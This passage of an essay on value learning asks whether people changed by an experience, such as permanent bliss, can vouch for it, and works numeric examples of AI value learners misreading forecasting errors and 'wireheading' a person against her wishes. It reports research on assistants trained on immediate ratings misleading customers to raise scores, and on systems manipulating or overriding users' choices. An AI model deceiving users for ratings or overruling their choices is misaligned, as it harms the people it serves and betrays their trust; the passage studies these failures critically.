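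We can tell the cases apart by asking whether the witnesses would have said anything different if the experience had been bad for them. Parents' happiness differs with their age and country, so their reports depend at least partly on how things have gone. The vampires' reports don't seem to vary with anything, since even the neighbour who would have hated the idea and never agreed to it is delighted.

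Better experiments would not remove this difficulty. Bloom describes a study by the economist Steven Levitt, who invited people undecided about a big change, such as quitting a job or leaving a partner, to flip a virtual coin on a website. People flipped it more than 20,000 times. Those who got heads were more likely to make the change, and they later reported being happier than those who got tails. Because the coin was random, the result can't come only from keener people making more changes. But Levitt still had to ask people after they had changed their lives. That hardly matters for quitting a job, which mostly leaves a person's idea of a good life intact. If the coin had assigned people to become vampires, the new vampires would also have reported being happier, but they would have been judging by values that the change had given them.

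### Patients and former patients

If experience simply made people right, everyone who had lived with a condition should rate it similarly. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 people who had lived with a colostomy, including 100 who had since had it reversed and regained normal bowel function. They also surveyed 567 members of the public online.

All three groups valued life with a colostomy using the time trade-off method, which measures how much lifespan a person would give up to avoid a condition. For example, someone who thinks 8 healthy years are as good as 10 years with a colostomy values life with a colostomy at 0.8. The former patients gave much lower values than the current patients did. Although they had lived with a colostomy, their values were similar to the public's.

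Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients were not accurately recalling their lives with a colostomy. They may have inferred how bad it had been from a general theory about colostomies. If so, they were judging their past the way people forecast their future, which would fit Gilbert's advice to ask people who are in the situation now.

The former patients may also have remembered correctly. In *Happily Hopeless*, a later study by Smith and colleagues, satisfaction rose among patients whose operations were permanent but not among those whose operations might be reversed. A similar difference could mean that the former patients really had a worse time. Or the current patients may have been wrong, if they had talked themselves into contentment with a situation they couldn't change. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the advice to trust people who have lived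 with a condition does not settle the matter when two such groups disagree.

This is a problem for an obvious test of permanent bliss, which is to make it temporary, bring someone out after a year and ask her how good it was. Although she would have lived both ways, she might remember the year through the same theories that other people use to forecast it. Or she might be desperate to return, as an addict is, which would show how much she wanted the state rather than how good it had been.

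### What a report from inside bliss would be worth

Suppose a woman who entered permanent bliss ten years ago tells her sister that it is extremely pleasant, and that the sister should come too. Her report of pleasure is good evidence because she knows her own feelings best, and it should count against forecasts of boredom or grief. It would be weaker evidence if the state made her say that she felt pleasure when she didn't, or made her crave its continuation without enjoying it.

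Her recommendation is much weaker evidence, because someone in bliss would recommend it almost regardless of whether it was good for people. Suppose the sister starts out thinking there is an even chance that bliss would be good for her. If people in bliss would recommend it 99 percent of the time when it is good for people and 98 percent of the time when it is not, the recommendation raises her confidence from 50 percent to about 50.3 percent. By comparison, suppose a friend recommended a new town, and she thought the friend would do so 90 percent of the time if the town suited her and 20 percent of the time if it didn't. Starting from the same even odds, her confidence that the town would suit her would rise to 82 percent.

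The recommendation isn't evidence against bliss either, since something that makes people approve of it can still be good for them. A hedonist like Rawlette doesn't need the recommendation, because if pleasure is the only thing good in itself, the report of the feeling settles the question. The blissful relative's testimony is unhelpful to the sister only if the sister thinks other things matter too, and in that case she is deciding whether they do.

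How much to discount the approval of a woman in bliss depends on what bliss does to the rest of her mind, which the description of bliss doesn't specify. A lobotomy can damage the abilities a patient would need to see what she had lost. If the woman in bliss could still follow an argument, remember what she had given up and explain why she thought the exchange was worth it, her sister could examine her reasons. If she could only repeat that it was wonderful, she would be more like one of the vampires.

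The forecaster, who judges permanent bliss from outside, has a similar problem. Gilbert and Ebert's students grew fonder of a photograph once they could not exchange it, and people may grow fond of an ordinary life for the same reason. Her approval of her present life is therefore partly a product of living it. But she can still regret things about it, as many people do, so her approval is better evidence than the approval of someone who would approve whatever happened.

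### Giving every self a weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew counts the values of a person's past, present and future selves rather than relying on one of them. As Crockett describes it, he treats the decision as a social dilemma among these selves and aims at the greatest general value for them. For each option, the person multiplies the value each self puts on that life by the self's weight and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total.

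In an invented example, Fay is considering permanent bliss. She used to value achievement, now values her friends, and would later value whichever life she ended up with.

| Self | Value of bliss | Value of ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 10 | 70 |
| Present | 20 | 60 |
| Future, in the life chosen | 100 | 60 |

If Fay gives her past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.6 and her future self 0.3, bliss scores 1 + 12 + 30 = 43 and ordinary life scores 7 + 36 + 18 = 61, so she should refuse. If she swaps the weights of her present and future selves, bliss scores 67 and ordinary life still scores 61, so she should accept. With her past self's weight fixed at 0.1, she should accept if her future self's weight is above about 0.53.

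Adding up the selves' ratings requires them to share one scale, and it is hard to know whether the blissful Fay's 100 is on the same scale as the present Fay's 60. Crockett compares this to the old problem of weighing one person's gains against another's. Both require comparing minds that have no access to each other.

The present self's numbers may not be stable either. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, point out that people often have no preference until someone asks for one. In one experiment they describe, students who were first asked whether they would pay $10 to attend their professor's poetry reading saw it more positively than students who were first asked whether they would attend if paid $10. If the wording of a question can change how people value a poetry reading, Fay's 20 for permanent bliss might have been 40 on another day.

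The hardest question is how much weight to give a self that the option created. A lobotomised future self could also get a large weight, and Pettigrew's sum would then favour the operation. Fay could avoid this by giving less weight to selves who share less of what she cares about now. McCoy and Ullman think people may be reluctant to become a self very unlike their present one, even a wonderful one, and suggest that psychologists study this. But weighting selves by how much they share Fay's present concerns brings back Paul's and Bloom's disagreement, this time about the weights. Someone persuaded by Paul would give the blissful Fay little weight, while someone persuaded by Bloom's vampire would ask why the Fay who will live through the next forty years should count for less than the one choosing this afternoon.

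### Ratings given in hindsight

AI developers face a version of this choice in deciding when to ask people for ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's answers and developers train it to give answers that score higher. Someone who rates advice as soon as she reads it is partly forecasting how it will turn out, so the system can raise its score by making her forecast too optimistic. For example, a shopping assistant might let a customer believe that a television has a feature it lacks. She might then rate the conversation highly and be annoyed when the television arrives without it.

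Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found that training on immediate ratings could make such assistants more satisfying to talk to and less useful. They propose asking for the rating only after the evaluator has seen a simulated account of what happened when the user acted on the advice. In tests on shopping, restaurant and online course advice, assistants trained this way helped users reach their goals better than those trained on immediate ratings, and they also did better in a study with human users. Liang and colleagues also argue mathematically that hindsight helps even when the AI system itself simulates the outcomes.

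Hindsight works here because the customer's standards don't change. She wants the same feature before and after she buys the television. Only her information has changed, so her later rating better measures whether she got what she wanted. The yogurt eaters' ratings were useful for much the same reason. Permanent bliss would change both her information and her standards. If developers collected ratings only from people already in permanent bliss, the system would get top ratings for putting them there, whatever they had wanted before.

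Simulated hindsight avoids this danger because the evaluator learns about the outcome without living through it. She could read about her thirtieth year in bliss and rate it by her present values, though she would still only be imagining the pleasure.

Many outcomes change the person judging them more than a new television does but less than permanent bliss would. A jazz course changes its students' tastes, but they sign up wanting that, so it seems fair to ask them afterwards whether it was any good. Developers could likewise count later ratings only where people had agreed beforehand to the change in themselves. For permanent bliss, though, they would have to get that agreement from people who had never experienced it.

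## Which way the errors would push a value learner

A value learner can't directly observe how much a person cares about pleasure, so it has to infer this from her choices, which depend on what she expected as well as what she values. If the learner is wrong about her expectations, it will also be wrong about her values, perhaps by enough to wirehead someone who would refuse. People's own errors probably lead them to underrate bliss a little, but a learner can either overestimate or underestimate how much they care about pleasure, depending on what it observes and what it assumes about human mistakes.

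### A concert and an offer of bliss

Suppose that pleasure comes in units and that Gail values each unit at $10. She expects a concert to give her 10 units, so the most she would pay for a ticket is $100. She buys one at that price, but the concert gives her only 6 units.

A value learner records Gail's limit of $100 and uses her ratings during the concert to measure her 6 units of pleasure. Because it assumes that people know what they are buying, it concludes that she was willing to pay $100 for 6 units of pleasure, or $16.67 a unit.

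Gail then gets an offer of permanent bliss, which would give her 1,000 units over the rest of her life. In return she would give up her present life, which she values at $12,000. At $10 a unit, bliss is worth $10,000 to her, so she refuses. The learner values the same bliss at $16,667 and wireheads her. (These sums are absurdly small for a whole life, but only the proportions matter.)

In general, let *w* be the true value of a unit of pleasure to a person, *f* the pleasure she forecasts and *e* the pleasure she experiences. She will pay up to *w* × *f*, and the learner divides that by *e*:

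learned weight = *w* × *f* / *e*

The learned weight is correct only if the forecast equals the experience. When people expect too much pleasure from the things they buy, the learner overestimates how much pleasure matters to them, which pushes it towards wireheading. For Gail, any overestimate above 20 percent is enough for the learner to favour wireheading, because it then values bliss at more than $12,000.

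When people expect too little, the learner errs the other way. Suppose Gail expects 4 units from a dinner with strangers and gets 8. She would pay at most $40 for the dinner, so the learner values a unit at $5 and bliss at $5,000. If the life she would give up were worth $8,000 to her, she would be better off in bliss, but the learner would keep her out.

Choices about bad experiences could push a learner further towards bliss, because people overestimate future distress more reliably than future pleasure. Suppose Gail would pay $100 to get out of a speech. She expects it to cause her 10 units of distress, but it would cause only 4. Going by the actual distress, the learner infers that she would pay $25 to avoid each unit. If it measures pleasure and distress on one scale, it would then value 1,000 units of bliss at $25,000.

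The learner would have got Gail's values right if it had recorded her forecast, since $100 divided by 10 units is $10 per unit. It would also have respected her refusal if she had overestimated bliss by the same proportion as the concert. If she expected 1,000 units from bliss but would really get 600, the learner would multiply 600 by $16.67 and value bliss at $10,000, as she did. It goes wrong because it takes a price per unit from a pleasure that fell short of her forecast and applies it to one that, by stipulation, does not.

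A learner can overrate pleasure even when people forecast perfectly. Suppose the concert does give Gail 10 units, but she values them at only $60 and pays the other $40 to support her brother, who is playing. A learner that assumes people buy concert tickets only for pleasure will infer that a unit is worth $10 to her, when it is worth $6.

### Two readings of a refusal

So far the learner has ignored Gail's refusal. Its estimates are inconsistent with that refusal, because someone who valued a unit of pleasure at $16.67 would have accepted. The learner has to conclude that she misjudged something. Suppose it works out that she misjudged the concert, and corrects its estimate to $10 a unit. It can now predict her refusal, but it still can't determine whether refusing was a mistake.

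Suppose that $5,000 of the $12,000 concerns her family. That $5,000 could be for the grief she expects to feel without them. She would actually grieve only while saying goodbye, a loss of, say, $2,000. Her losses then total $9,000, bliss is worth $10,000, and refusing cost her $1,000. Or the $5,000 could be what being part of her family's life is worth to her, whatever she feels. In that case, correcting her forecast would change nothing, and she was right to refuse, because accepting would have cost her $2,000.

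Both readings put her losses at $12,000 when she makes the choice, so both predict that she will refuse. More offers of the same kind would not distinguish the two readings, because on both she would turn down 1,100 units of bliss and accept 1,300.

Other choices may not rule out the grief reading. If Gail pays into a fund that will support her daughter only after Gail is dead, she seems to care about her daughter apart from any feeling she will have. But a learner that starts from the grief reading could suppose that she is buying peace of mind now.

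### Why more behaviour does not settle it

The problem is a mild case of a general one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner, neither of which can be observed. The reward function scores each thing she could do by how much she wants it. The planner turns those scores into behaviour and accounts for all her biases and mistakes.

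"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always suppose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Even a complete record of what Gail would do in every possible situation would therefore not rule out any theory of what she values. A learner can't play safe either, because whatever it does, there is some reward function on which it does at least half as badly as it possibly could.

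Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any could be. In one, Gail wants nothing and happens to behave as she does. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. In the third, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. Every sensible explanation also has an equally simple opposite, in which her values are reversed and she pursues them so badly that she behaves the same way.

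They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, since it must specify each of her biases and how strong it is. If so, a learner that favors simpler explanations will favor a wrong one.

Armstrong and Mindermann think we can work out what other people want because we share assumptions about what a reasonable person would want and which mistakes she would make. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could infer them from observation alone. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging by his confidence. We could tell which if we could read the procedure in her head and knew what its parts stood for.

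A learner could dismiss the absurd explanations by assuming that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. That assumption doesn't settle how to read Gail's refusal, because she is fairly good at getting what she wants on both readings. The learner would need a more specific assumption about whether her family can matter to her apart from how she feels. Nozick and Rawlette disagree about much the same question, so a designer who built in either answer would be taking a side.

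Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a system that can change the person it is learning from, by manipulative advertising or, at the extreme, by brain surgery, so that she behaves as if she had different values. Her new behaviour could mean either that she would always have wanted these things in her new circumstances or that the system overrode what she wanted. If the learner wireheaded Gail and then watched her choose to stay, it could conclude that it had been right about her. The more irrational a person is, the more such a system expects to gain by taking over her choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model has no term for self-determination that would count against this.

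### Attempts to model and learn human errors

Since behaviour alone is not enough, researchers have to add assumptions. They have mostly studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from what she does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two ways to make the system's model of human behaviour more realistic. Researchers can build in what they know about human psychology, or they can try to learn the pattern of errors from data.

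The program in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers a simulated person's preferences from her trips through a small town to get lunch, allowing that she may have false beliefs or give in to temptation. In one case she eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A program that assumed she was rational would infer that she prefers doughnuts. But on the day she eats at the café, she takes a long route that avoids the doughnut shop, as someone who knew her own weakness might. The 2015 program gave a 59 percent probability that she preferred the café, and 54 percent of the 50 people who saw the same three trips agreed.

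Both figures are close to 50%. Several explanations often fit the same walk. When a walker reached the café after a detour past a closed noodle shop, some people thought she hadn't known the shop was closed, while others thought she was avoiding doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues checked their program against human judges because people are good at guessing each other's tastes in familiar situations, but they say the field needs other standards. People judging Gail's refusal would disagree for the same reasons philosophers do.

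Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the errors instead. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several long nights. If a system wrongly attributes this to a preference for immediate rewards, it may infer that he enjoys writing at night and delete the draft so that he can enjoy writing it again. The wireheading of Gail rests on a similar mistake, because the learner treats a bad forecast as a strong desire.

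Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of people moving around a grid with good and bad squares. Some were impatient, some were overconfident or underconfident, and half also chose somewhat at random. A neural network learned how each kind planned, and then inferred from this which squares they wanted to reach. The researchers scored each method by the reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum.

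| What the network assumed or learned | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people plan perfectly | 67.0 |
| Assumed that people plan well but choose somewhat at random | 79.7 |
| Learned their errors from tasks with known goals | 89.5 |
| Learned their errors after starting from perfect planning | about 86 |
| Learned their errors with no starting assumption | about 0 |

Learning people's errors worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network was an imprecise planner. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning program scored 98.1, while the two successful learning methods scored about 87 and 86. The exact program needed the right assumption, though, and scored only 8.7 when the person's choices were somewhat random. The system in the last row of the table tried to learn values and errors together with nothing to constrain them, and it learned neither,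 as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

The methods that worked are hard to transfer to permanent bliss because they require the same person to make the same kinds of errors across similar tasks. Forecasting errors vary with the event, and a learner trained on Gail's errors about concerts and job rejections would have no examples of her errors about a pleasure that lasts. It would also need either some cases where her values were already known or a guarantee that her refusal was close to right.

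In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and tested a value learner that treated them as rational but slightly random. The learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. A learner that assumed the right type of bias, but not its exact strength, did better than the first learner.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one, provided the learner knows the bias. In their driving example, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether or not she likes speed, while a short-sighted one pulls out to overtake only if she likes speed. In their tests on small random problems, every bias could help the learner except the one modelled on loss aversion, which is one of the errors most likely to affect a decision to refuse permanent bliss.

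### What recent work adds

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer what a driver pays attention to from how she drives. They tested the method on simulated drivers in real road scenes from a data set released by Waymo, the driverless car company. The method is relevant here because focalism is also an error of attention. But drivers mostly want to arrive without crashing, so a strange manoeuvre probably means that they missed something. We don't know what someone who refuses bliss wants, so we can't as easily infer from her refusal that she missed something.

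People also learn what they like as they go along. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a system that watches someone do this, such as a film service whose customer is still finding out that she likes thrillers. They consider people whose choices improve until, on average, they lose almost nothing compared with always making the best choice. The system can identify the best option by copying the person's last choice. But they prove that no system is guaranteed to learn how much more the person likes that option than the others. A system can learn these differences if the person keeps choosing every option now and then, and chooses the better ones more often according to a known rule.

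This helps with concerts, because after enough disappointing evenings Gail would expect 6 units and pay $60, and the learner would infer a value of $10 a unit. But many of the most important purchases happen only once, and people often don't notice their errors even when events repeat. To judge whether the pleasure of bliss outweighs everything Gail would lose, the learner has to estimate how much she values each, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues show it can't always do. Her consistent preference for thrillers over westerns, for example, doesn't show how much a thriller is worth to her.

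Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a result similar to the concert example. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses among options that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and learns from the results. A biased person misperceives some of those results. Suppose a man's favourite restaurant serves a good meal 80 percent of the time, but he registers only three out of four good meals as good. He will behave exactly like an unbiased man whose favourite restaurant serves a good meal 60 percent of the time. The paper shows that no amount of data on such people's choices can tell them apart, and in its simulations the best available classifiers were right half the time. Likewise, a person who wants pleasure moderately and expects too much of concerts will pay the same for a concert as one who wants pleasure more and expects the right amount.

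An observer can detect some biases by intervening. Biechy and colleagues consider a person who explains away failures when she is already confident in an option. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person gives up on it, but the biased person keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell them apart fairly reliably. The test can be useless for someone like the man in the restaurant, whose misperception doesn't depend on what he expects. Biechy and colleagues think that even 16 forced failures would be intolerable for real users, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes. A comparable test of Gail's forecast would require putting her into bliss to see what happened.

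Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should follow people's aspirations instead of the preferences their behaviour reveals. They point out that people say they value health and close relationships, then stay up late scrolling through videos. A value learner trained on the scrolling would give immediate pleasure a lot of weight and lean towards bliss, while one trained on what people say would lean away, since most people in surveys say they would refuse a life of pure pleasure.

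One reader of *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* trusted people's behaviour and thought that what they say they would do is nearly worthless. The reader pointed to the pull of the online game World of Warcraft and predicted that the streets would be deserted if experience machines were easy to get. This may be right about what people would do. But the reader also compared the machine's pull to heroin's, and craving something is poor evidence that it is good.

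Kazeev and Phan want AI systems to learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences. That is the right target for Gail on either reading, since accurate information would change her mind only if her $5,000 reflected grief and not the worth of her family. But to predict what an informed Gail would say, the learner must already know which reading is true. They also propose judging a system by outcomes instead of approval, with the outcome that counts depending on the user's goal. A designer who chose pleasure as the outcome would send everyone into bliss.

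They recognise that a system trained on outcomes might learn to deceive people for their own good, and they treat honesty as a limit that no benefit can override. This would stop a learner from luring Gail into bliss with a false description, but an honest learner could still be wrong about whether she should go.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at several AI companies, argues that AI should support human flourishing, which covers meaning, character and close relationships as well as health and satisfaction with life. A learner with that aim would count Gail's family separately from her feelings about them. It would therefore assume the reading on which she was right to refuse, and would lean away from bliss. The paper warns that a system with hidden assumptions about the good life can become paternalistic, and argues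 that users should be able to choose its aims.

### Three learners

Three simple learners, all programmed with the fact that Gail values a unit of pleasure at $10, show how much what a learner infers depends on how it treats error.

A face-value learner takes every refusal as correct and never wireheads anyone who has refused, so its only possible mistake with these people is wrongly withholding bliss. It would leave Gail out even if she refused only because she overestimated her grief. It can also wrongly wirehead people who accept, such as a man who accepts because he underrates the life he has. Since most people seem likely to refuse, most of its mistakes would probably be leaving people out.

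An averaging learner corrects everyone by the typical impact bias. If it assumes that people expect twice as much feeling as they get, and so halves everything, bliss falls to $5,000 and Gail's losses to $6,000. Her refusal stands, because halving both values doesn't change which is larger.

But a designer could reasonably halve only her losses and leave bliss at $10,000, since bliss does not fade and the evidence for overestimation is strongest for bad feelings. The learner would then put her losses at $6,000 and wirehead her. That choice happens to be right if the $5,000 was grief, although her true losses would then be $9,000. If the $5,000 was what her family is worth to her, the learner has treated a value as a forecasting error. An average correction also ignores how much people differ, and some refusers will have forecast their feelings accurately. If the learner instead halved only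 the pleasure of bliss, on the grounds that people overestimate good feelings too, it would err toward refusing bliss.

An undecided learner gives a probability to each reading. If *q* is the probability that the $5,000 was mistaken grief, accepting bliss has an expected value to Gail of

*q* × $1,000 − (1 − *q*) × $2,000

which is positive only if *q* is above two thirds. At even odds the learner leaves her alone, and at 80 percent it wireheads her. Her refusal fits both readings equally well, so it does nothing to change *q*, and the learner will act on whatever probability its designers gave it.

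| Learner | If the $5,000 was mistaken grief | If it was the worth of her family |
|---|---|---|
| Face-value | Leaves her out, which costs her $1,000 | Leaves her out, correctly |
| Averaging, halves only her losses | Wireheads her, correctly | Wireheads her, which costs her $2,000 |
| Undecided, *q* = 50 percent | Leaves her out, which costs her $1,000 | Leaves her out, correctly |
| Undecided, *q* = 80 percent | Wireheads her, correctly | Wireheads her, which costs her $2,000 |

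"Correctly" here means only that she ends up better off by her own values. The table leaves out the wrong done by overruling her, which would count against wireheading in every row where that happens.

An unlikely interpretation with very large stakes can sway the undecided learner, even though it seems the most careful of the three. Suppose it is 95 percent sure that Gail was right to refuse, and gives a 5 percent chance that she could picture only a faint version of bliss. In that case, bliss would really give her 6,000 units, worth $60,000, and accepting it would gain her $48,000. The expected gain is 5 percent of $48,000, or $2,400, and the expected loss is 95 percent of $2,000, or $1,900. The learner therefore wireheads her, although it is nearly certain that she was right. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same danger and compare it to Pascal's argument that even a small chance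 of God's existence is reason enough to believe.

An unlikely interpretation can also push the learner the other way. Suppose it assigns another 5 percent probability to Gail having underestimated how much her family means to her, so that accepting would leave her $50,000 worse off. The expected value of bliss falls to −$1,900, and the learner leaves her alone. The outcome for Gail therefore depends on which unlikely possibilities the learner's designers thought to include.
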